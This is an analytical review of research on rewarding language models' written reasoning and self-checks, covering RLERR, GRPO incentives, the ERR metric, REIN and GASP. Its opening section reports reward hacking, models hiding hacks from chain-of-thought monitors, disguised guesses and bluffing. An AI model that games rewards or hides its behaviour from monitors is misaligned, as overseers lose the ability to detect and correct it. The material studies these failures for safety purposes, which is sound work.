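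## Does rewarding written reasoning hide faults instead of removing them?

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, models that had learned to bluff kept some internal trace of the right verdict while writing the wrong one. Rewarding written reasoning could similarly make it differ from what the model does internally. Training makes high-scoring text more likely, and a model can produce such text either by improving how it reaches its answer or by reaching the answer as before and describing the process differently.

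Suppose a coding model can pass a weak test by printing the expected output, and the trainer subtracts 0.5 whenever the written reasoning mentions this shortcut. GRPO then gives four responses these advantages:

| Response | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
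| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Makes a genuine attempt and fails | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.51 |

The penalty discourages the open shortcut as intended, but it also reinforces the silent one more strongly than before. If no genuine attempt succeeds, the silent shortcut gets the highest advantage in the group. A model can usually learn to leave out the sentence that reveals the shortcut more easily than it can learn to solve the problem.

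### The Gemini 4 Argon result

Google has reported a case of this. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. They give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The measurements are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the passage. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over the course of training:

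- Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% fairly measures the increase in hacking, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A trainer who counted hacking terms would have thought the penalty was working well, even though the model was hacking more than before and still mentioning most of its hacks.

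In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of hacks stayed roughly constant. Training might have made the model terser for reasons unrelated to the penalty, so this comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacks, though it is only one comparison with one small run.

Similarly, *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) reports that among runs with the same near-zero suspicion score, the share of responses that involved cheating ranged from 9% to 94%.

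### From punishing admissions to rewarding checks

Rewarding the model for adding good reflections differs less than it seems from punishing it for an admission, as the Argon penalty did, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. A bonus of 0.5 for every response that *doesn't* mention a shortcut therefore has exactly the same effect as a penalty of 0.5 for every response that does. Either method can teach the model to hide faults if a frank account of poor reasoning scores lower than a good-looking one.

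Under RLERR, rewarding written reasoning sometimes hides faults instead of removing them. If a model guesses an answer and writes "I can't justify this, but 9 seems right," the judge would probably treat this as vague doubt and give it 3 to 5 out of 10. An invented derivation would score higher if the judge didn't notice it was invented.

A simple model shows when this matters. Let *g* be the chance that a guess is right and *v* the chance that sound reasoning reaches the right answer. A right answer earns 1, and reasoning that looks sound earns another *s*. The judge sees through a disguised guess with probability *d*, and then withholds *s*. The expected rewards are:

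frank guess: g

disguised guess: g + (1 − d)s

sound reasoning: v + s

Disguising a guess beats admitting it unless the judge catches every disguise. It also beats sound reasoning when:

g − v > ds

If guesses are right 50% of the time, sound reasoning succeeds 30% of the time and *s* is 0.5, disguised guesses earn more reward on average unless the judge catches more than 40% of them. When sound reasoning succeeds at least as often as guessing, it is the better policy as long as the judge catches some disguised guesses. The incentive to disguise a guess is therefore strongest on problems that the model can't yet solve properly, which are often also the hardest for a judge.

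The case for rewarding reflections is much stronger on other problems. Zhou and Tao cite Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), who distinguish rewards on reasoning that are aligned with the outcome reward, unrelated to it, or in conflict with it. When the two conflict, training can preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing any discussion of it. The Argon penalty created such a conflict, because the shortcut earned reward and mentioning it reduced that reward. In the equation example, the two rewards are aligned, because a reflection that exposes the faulty expansion earns a higher score from the judge under RLERR and also leads to the right answer, x = 11.

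The more likely failure is then too much visible checking, like the extra self-correction phrases that Qwen3-8B learned from a single rubric score. Such phrases need not reflect real doubt. The Argon penalty would have hidden a warning from someone reading the reasoning, while a badly judged reflection reward might add a reassuring check that played no part in the answer.

How easily a model can add such checks depends on whether it needs to reason in writing and how well it can control what it writes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies both as indirect measures of *monitorability*, which is how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some architectural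 changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it wrote. OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

### A reward that makes reasoning more revealing

Rewarding the reasoning can also have the opposite effect. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. The quantity is *mutual information*, which in this setting is the average over many responses of:

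log₂ (probability of the output given the question and reasoning / probability of the output given the question alone)

If reading the reasoning raises the probability of the model's output from 0.2 to 0.8, that response contributes 2 bits to the reward. The reward uses no labels or monitor, so reasoning earns nothing extra for looking innocent. Openly writing "I will print the expected output" in the reasoning should score well, because it makes the output easy to predict.

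Bakker and Anwar tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative through compression, earlier training against a monitor, or fine-tuning on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three cases. In models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict and the reasoning more relevant to the final answer.

This is good evidence that rewarding reasoning doesn't always make it less honest. But the method rewards reasoning for matching the output, whether or not either is correct. Like labels from sampled continuations, it can't distinguish an empty "Yes, 36 has 9 divisors" from a full list of the divisors.

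### Scoring the reasoning or the final response

The RLERR judge reads the whole response, including the chain of thought. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead rewards a self-assessment that follows the proof in the final response, so the model can work through possible errors in its chain of thought without a grader scoring how it expresses them. The DeepSeekMath-V2 design has two advantages for someone trying to find hidden faults.

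If the grader doesn't reward the private reasoning, a monitor can compare it with the final answer. For example, if the model doubts a lemma while thinking and then reports no problems with the proof, a monitor that reads both can spot the discrepancy. When a grader has rewarded both texts for looking careful, agreement between them is weaker evidence that the report is accurate.

The other difference is that DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards an accurate report of a flaw that the model can't repair, whereas RLERR instructs its judge to class an error as superficial if the model names it but doesn't fix it. This matters most on problems the model can't solve, where a frank report of the flaw is the most useful thing it can write.

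Training still shapes reasoning that isn't scored, because a reward for the final response also reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Zhou and Tao cite a finding by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) that training on outputs alone can make reasoning less transparent, even on tasks that weren't part of the training.

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this with rewards that conflicted with the instructions. They trained three open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on three tasks. In one, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to responses that exceeded it. In another, the model had to score two responses that people liked equally, and the reward favoured the one from a particular company's model. In the third, the reward went to programs that passed some but not all of the tests. For comparison, they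 trained each model with a reward that matched the instructions.

By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards hacked them in 87% of responses on average, compared with 5% for the other models. A monitoring model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks, even though no grader had penalised the models for mentioning them. The reasoning mostly discussed the task as the prompt described it, while the output followed what the reward had reinforced. In the word-limit task, for example, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that length.

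This is consistent with Google's comparison run, in which mentions of hacks held steady when the grader couldn't see the reasoning. The Argon model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks at the start, so it had a habit that the penalty could suppress, whereas Yan and Hewitt's models learned behaviour that the prompt gave them no reason to discuss. Hiding the reasoning from the grader removes one cause of concealment, but it can't fix a flawed outcome reward.

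To remedy this, the researchers put a description of the actual reward in the prompt. They collected high-reward and low-reward responses from different stages of training and had a language model propose descriptions of what was being rewarded. They kept the description that raised an untrained model's reward the most, then trained with it in the prompt. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the researchers did not need to know the flaw in advance. The same approach might reveal that a reflection judge rewards long passages or certain phrases, but they did not test it on one.

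### Why some developers leave private reasoning alone

For a company that monitors its models, the main reason not to score private reasoning is that this reasoning provides evidence that outputs may lack. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that reading a model's reasoning could reveal reward hacking far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs, and that a weaker model could do the monitoring. According to Zhou and Tao's summary of these results, penalising a model for what such a monitor finds can remove the visible evidence faster than the behaviour.

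Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called readable reasoning a "fragile" opportunity for safety and urged developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. They accepted that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour. One reason is that written reasoning doesn't always faithfully describe how a model reached its answer (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025).

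Google currently does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and says that monitorability has so far relied partly on the chain of thought. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with probes of a model's internal activity, then uses a model to review its behaviour, then automated investigations, and finally human responders. It also discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate or evade.

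The protection may be weakening anyway. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over their written reasoning. Cheng later pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this kind of control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet. If models are gaining such control from ordinary reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's November study suggests, developers have more reason to avoid rewarding them for using it.

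If the trainer doesn't reward or penalise the reasoning, it can't discourage response C for adding digits or give D credit for the correct factorisation before its mistake. Without the step scores that PAPO and VeriGate use, the trainer also gets no training signal from a problem whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

Using the scores only to choose training examples, as PROF does, reduces the pressure on the written reasoning but doesn't remove it. A developer can remove it by using the judge only for audits and keeping its scores out of training. Tu and colleagues note that reasoning hidden from users can still be audited, and that hiding it reduces the risk of leaking private information. They also warn that small changes, such as reordering the options, can shift an LLM judge's results by as much as the improvements that papers report. An audit can show that a model's self-checks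 are empty, but the developer then has to fix them through the tasks, the tests or the final response.

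## Does the combined reward make self-checks less shallow?

RLERR, published in January 2026, is the method aimed most directly at superficial checks. Wang and colleagues used it to train two small reasoning models, and both became more accurate. But most of their measurements don't show whether the models' checks got better at finding errors. Other groups have tested this more directly, using other rewards.

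### Critiques first, then reinforcement learning

Before any reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on critiques of solutions. The idea comes from Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, who trained models on critiques that GPT-4o had written. The RLERR version, *self-critique fine-tuning* (SCFT), needs no stronger model:

1. The model solves a problem.
2. It gets its solution back, writes a critique and gives a final answer.
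3. A program compares that answer with the known one and discards the critique if they differ.
4. The model trains to write the remaining critiques when shown the same problems and solutions.

In the paper's example, a tangent AB and a secant ACD run from a point A to a circle, with AC and AB in the ratio 2 to 3. Triangle ABC has an area of 20, and the task is to find the area of triangle CBD. Since AB² = AC × AD, AC and CD are in the ratio 4 to 5. Triangles ABC and CBD have the same height from B, so the area is 20 × 5/4 = 25. The model first multiplied by 4/5 and got 16. In its critique, it worked through the ratio again, got 25, and traced the difference to the inverted fraction.

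That is a good critique, but the filter would also have kept a bad one. A critique that ignores the solution and solves the problem from scratch passes if its answer is right. A bare "yes, this is correct" after a correct solution also passes. The filter checks only the final answer, so it has the same weakness as an outcome reward.

The reinforcement learning used GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 competition-level problems, with eight responses to each problem. Because computing resources were limited, the researchers ran this stage only on DeepScaleR-1.5B and a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model but did not train it with reinforcement learning. As a comparison for SCFT, they also fine-tuned each model on the same number of its own correct solutions (*self-distillation*).

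| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 55.6% | 39.4% | 91.9% | 47.1% | 58.5% |
| 7B | Self-distillation | 57.9% | 40.2% | 89.8% | 48.5% | 59.1% |
| 7B | SCFT | 60.2% | 45.4% | 92.4% | 48.7% | 61.7% |
| 7B | SCFT, then RLERR | 63.1% | 48.1% | 92.2% | 57.0% | 65.1% |
| 1.5B | None | 40.2% | 28.5% | 87.7% | 32.3% | 47.2% |
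| 1.5B | Self-distillation | 37.3% | 29.8% | 87.2% | 30.2% | 46.1% |
| 1.5B | SCFT | 41.3% | 28.3% | 87.3% | 32.3% | 47.3% |
| 1.5B | SCFT, then RLERR | 44.2% | 31.0% | 89.5% | 37.9% | 50.7% |

Critiques helped the 7B model an average of 2.6 points more than its own correct solutions did. They barely changed the 1.5B model, and Wang and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to learn from them. Reinforcement learning then added 3.4 points to both averages.

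About 60% of the 7B model's gain in that last stage came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, although the training problems were all mathematics. A general habit of careful checking could explain this, but so could other changes, such as fewer responses running out of tokens before they reach an answer. Ordinary RLVR also raises accuracy, and the paper gives no result for a 7B model trained from the same starting point on an outcome reward alone, so we can't tell how much of the 3.4-point gain came from the reflection reward.

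### What each reward contributed

Unlike the 7B results, the 1.5B results include a comparison of the combined reward with each reward alone, but only on AIME 2024. Accuracy stalled at around 42–44% during training with either the outcome reward or the reflection reward alone, and peaked near 49% with both. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two rewards reinforce each other.

But in the paper's main results, the 1.5B model trained with both rewards scores 44.2% on the same exam, about where training with either reward alone stalled. The 49% is the highest point on a fluctuating curve, and a difference of five percentage points on this exam is only one and a half problems. The combined reward may well be better, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

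It is also unclear how the two rewards were combined. The text describes adding the reflection reward to an outcome reward, but the formula for the training objective contains only the judge's score, and the paper gives no weight for mixing the two. The weight matters because the judge's scores run from 0 to 10 and an outcome reward is usually 0 or 1. Suppose a right answer with a routine check scores 4, and a wrong answer with an impressive-looking correction scores 7. Adding the outcome reward gives totals of 5 and 7, so training favours the wrong answer. Dividing the judge's score by 10 first gives totals of 1.4 and 0.7, so training favours the right one.

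### The Effective Reflection Ratio

To measure the quality of reflection, Wang and colleagues use the Effective Reflection Ratio (ERR). They count the reflections in each response by looking for keywords, then calculate:

ERR = reflections in correct responses / reflections in all responses

Averaged over the four benchmarks, ERR rose from 0.38 to 0.54 for the 7B model and from 0.42 to 0.52 for the 1.5B one.

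The paper defines an effective reflection as one that contributes to a correct solution, but its ERR formula counts every reflection in a correct response, whether or not it contributed. Suppose a model writes ten responses with four reflections each, and seven of the answers are right. Its ERR is 28/40 = 0.7, the same as its accuracy. The two are equal whenever every response has the same number of reflections. If all ten answers are right, ERR is 1, even if every reflection is just "yes, that's correct".

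ERR therefore rises when a model gets more answers right, with no change in how it reflects. Dividing ERR by accuracy removes this effect:

ERR / accuracy = average reflections per correct response / average reflections per response

For the 7B model, the results are:

| Benchmark | Before training | After SCFT | After RLERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
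| MATH-500 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

On the three mathematics benchmarks, training changed how reflections were distributed between right and wrong responses. On AIME 2024, wrong responses contained about 3.6 times as many reflections as right ones before training and about 1.7 times as many afterwards. On GPQA Diamond, ERR rose from 0.46 to 0.51, but only because accuracy rose.

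Better checking is only one possible cause of this change. For example, if six of ten responses are right, with 5 reflections each, and four are wrong, with 15 each, ERR is 30/90, or 0.33. If the model then adds five empty double-checks to each right response, ERR rises to 60/120, or 0.5. If it instead halves the reflections in its wrong responses, perhaps by repeating itself less, ERR rises to 30/60, also 0.5. In both cases, accuracy stays at 60% and no check has found an error.

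Less repetitive reasoning would be useful, and the paper's showcase example is consistent with it. The trained model used 14,556 tokens and kept the correct answer, 211, while the untrained model used 32,225 tokens and didn't keep it. But one pair of responses isn't enough to draw a conclusion.

ERR can also rise without any training on critiques. When the researchers fine-tuned the 7B model on complete solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its ERR on AIME 2024 rose from 0.26 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 after SCFT. The model may have learned from the reflections in R1's solutions, but it may equally have learned to solve problems with less fumbling.

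### Correcting another model's answers

The best evidence in the paper is a small test of how well each version of the 7B model corrects another model's answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct answered the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and got 7 right. Each version then critiqued those answers and gave its own. The first three columns below are counts converted from the paper's percentages. The last column is the expected number of right answers when the same version solves the exam alone.

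| Critic | Wrong answers fixed (of 23) | Right answers spoiled (of 7) | Right after correction | Right when solving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 | About 17 |
| SCFT | 4 | 1 | 10 | About 18 |
| SCFT, then RLERR | 9 | 1 | 15 | About 19 |
| Fine-tuned on critiques by R1 | 6 | 1 | 12 | About 18 |

The increase from 1 repair to 9 is large and probably not luck, even with so few problems. The increase from 4 to 9 could more easily be luck, but it is still interesting because the reinforcement learning scored reflections in the model's own solutions and never involved critiquing anyone else's.

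The last column makes the result harder to interpret. The untrained model could solve about 17 of these problems, but it got only 6 right after reading another model's answers, so it must often have deferred to a wrong answer. The trained model deferred much less, but it still did worse than if it had ignored the other model's work and solved the problems from scratch. It may have fixed all nine answers by starting over, without finding any faulty steps. A model rewarded only for correct answers might also have learned to defer less, but the test didn't include one.

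Correcting someone else's answer may also be easier than correcting your own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how often models correct the same error in their own output and in outside text. The "blind spot" rate, which measures errors that a model would catch in outside text but misses in its own, averaged 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model in 2025, it was 41.4%. On school arithmetic, outside errors prompted 179.5% more words like "wait" than the model's own errors.

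Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, according to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026). So the wording of a check can prompt a model to look for an error it would otherwise have missed. *Self-Correction Bench* links the blind spot to training data with few examples of correction. The blind spot may therefore be smaller in the models RLERR starts from, which often write "wait".

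### A reward for judging one's own draft

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler reward in a cleaner comparison. The model reasons to a draft answer, writes a reflection that judges whether the draft is reliable, and then gives a final answer. A program checks the draft, and the reflection earns +1 if its verdict matches the program's result and −1 if it doesn't. A verdict of "uncertain" counts as a rejection. The weights are 8 for a right final answer and 2 for the verdict, so a right answer earns more than a wrong one whatever the verdict.

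The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on school arithmetic with and without the verdict reward, keeping the starting model, the settings and the other rewards the same:

| Reward | Wrong drafts that the reflection endorsed | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 28.0% | 84.6% |
| Answer, format and verdict | 19.0% | 85.2% |

The test set has 1,319 questions. If the drafts were about as accurate as the final answers, the number of wrong drafts the model endorsed fell from about 57 to about 37. The model got much better at flagging its mistakes, but its ability to fix them hardly improved.

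A model can also lower the first figure by rejecting every draft, and Huang and colleagues don't report how many right drafts the model rejected in this comparison. They do report results for the full REIN method, which adds a reward for saying "I don't know" when all 16 sampled attempts fail. With that method, the model's verdicts matched the facts more closely by a measure that rejecting every draft wouldn't improve.

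With the full method, increasing reflection from one round to three cut the share of wrong drafts that the model endorsed from 11% to 6%. But the share of all questions it answered correctly also fell, from 85.0% to 77.9%, partly because it declined to answer more often. Choosing the number of rounds by endorsed mistakes alone would therefore favor three rounds, despite the lower accuracy.

Unlike RLERR's judgment, the verdict reward does not depend on the content of the reflection. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the model locates the faulty step.

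### Planting mistakes

A direct way to test whether a model's checks find errors is to insert an error into its reasoning. Wang and colleagues didn't do this, but another group did with DeepScaleR-1.5B, the model that RLERR started from.

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, selected arithmetic questions that the model answered correctly four times out of four. For each question, they cut off one of its correct solutions at the start or a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. GPT-5 then rewrote the next tenth or so of the solution to include a misleading step, and the model continued from there. It reached the right answer only 14.3% of the time, so any checks it wrote did little to correct an error already in the solution.

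The GASP training method has the model play two roles. As the *polluter*, it corrupts part of a correct solution and earns a reward if the continuation fails. As the *agent*, it continues from the corrupted text and earns a reward if it still reaches the right answer. Both rewards depend only on the final answer, so no judge scores the quality of a check.

At first the agent almost never recovers, so whole groups of responses earn zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from. GASP therefore adds some imitation. The model sees the original and corrupted passages side by side and writes a short repair, then trains to produce that repair when it can see only the corrupted passage. The results for DeepScaleR-1.5B were:

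| Training | Recovers from a planted error | Finds and explains the first error in a given solution | Fixes its own wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 13.8% | 0.2% |
| Self-play without repairs | 36.7% | 18.3% | 1.9% |
| Self-play with repairs by GPT-5 | 56.0% | 27.8% | 2.6% |
| GASP | 98.6% | 90.2% | 8.2% |

The second column is especially relevant because a model can't do well there by solving the problem again. It has to identify the first wrong step and explain what is wrong with it. A small model can evidently learn this without a reward for the quality of its reflections, as long as the training problems contain errors to find. The imitation also gives the model some guidance on how to repair those errors, so the success isn't due to outcome rewards alone.

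After training, the model recovered from nearly every planted error, but it fixed only 8.2% of its own wrong solutions when it saw them again (last column). One reason is that it had just failed those problems, whereas the planted errors were in problems it could reliably solve.

Natural errors are also of a different kind. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that only 32.9% of failed solutions contain a false equation. In one example without any, the model multiplies 16 eggs by the 3 eaten at breakfast, a step the question never calls for, and then calculates everything correctly. In 47.5% of 1,068 failures, the model had correctly carried out a wrong plan or correctly solved a question it had misread. Repeating the arithmetic can't reveal such a mistake. The model has to reread the question, and a reward for careful recalculation wouldn't necessarily teach it to do that.

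When an error is planted in a model's reasoning, a correct final answer doesn't prove that a written check caught it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted false statements such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of several models. Three of these were larger relatives of RLERR's 7B model, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. On school arithmetic, these three explicitly corrected the error in under 6% of cases. In 55–78% of cases, the error carried through to the end of the reasoning, but the final answer was still correct. In one case, the reasoning ended at $20, but the model then gave the correct answer of $18.

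The researchers used new questions to test whether the model had memorised the answers, and hid the question to test whether it was just solving the problem again at the end. The pattern persisted in both tests. They conclude that the model detects some errors internally without mentioning them. This hidden correction nearly vanished for natural errors: when no mistakes were planted, at most 1.9% of responses had wrong reasoning followed by a right answer.

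Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within its written reasoning in 42.7% of cases on school arithmetic and 81.9% on harder problems. A reward for written reflection might move a model from the first pattern to this one. That would make its reasoning easier to follow, but accuracy might hardly change, because many of the final answers were already right.

Outcome rewards alone don't seem to improve a model's internal detection of mistakes. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* tests this with probes on 13 successive checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. The chance that a probe ranked a planted mistake above a sound step stayed between about 80% and 84%, with no improvement beyond the margin of error. No comparable measurement exists for RLERR.

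### Whether the checks make a difference

Another way to test whether RLERR makes self-checks more useful is to remove them and measure how much accuracy falls. Long and colleagues interrupted every recheck in their models, including the 7B model that RLERR starts from. That model's average accuracy fell from 66.7% to 64.2%, with a drop of 3.4 points on MATH-500 and 0.8 on AIME 2024. Its rechecks therefore added about 2.5 points before any training with a reflection reward. If RLERR made them more useful, removing them from the trained model should lower accuracy by more than that, but nobody seems to have tried this. There also seems to be no independent replication of RLERR.

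Removing checks one at a time would be less informative. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or altering a single step rarely matters, because the model can recover the answer from the remaining steps. A useful check could therefore look worthless because another check served the same purpose.

Without such a test, it remains plausible that RLERR's accuracy gains came mostly from better first answers rather than better corrections, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues don't report how often or in which direction the trained model's answer changes within a response, or how well the judge's scores agree with those of human experts.

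But a combined reward can make a model rely more on its written reasoning. Yu and colleagues added one of their two measures of written reasoning at a time to the outcome reward. The first is the average gap between the answer's probability at ten points in the reasoning and its final probability. The second is whether the reasoning can stand alone without the question.

With the combined reward, accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone, but the reasoning became more influential and more self-sufficient. Training on either measure generally improved the other, which makes simple reward hacking less likely. One obvious way to game the self-sufficiency measure is to copy the question into the reasoning, but the improvement remained when any restatement of the question was removed before scoring.

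These rewards apply to reasoning as a whole, and the first would penalize many self-checks. Suppose a model settles on its answer after 80 of 100 tokens. The probability differs from its final value at about 80% of the points measured. If the model then spends another 100 tokens confirming the answer, that share falls to 40%, which halves the reward. Listing all nine divisors of 36 would lower the reward as much as an equally long passage that only repeats "yes, 9 is correct".
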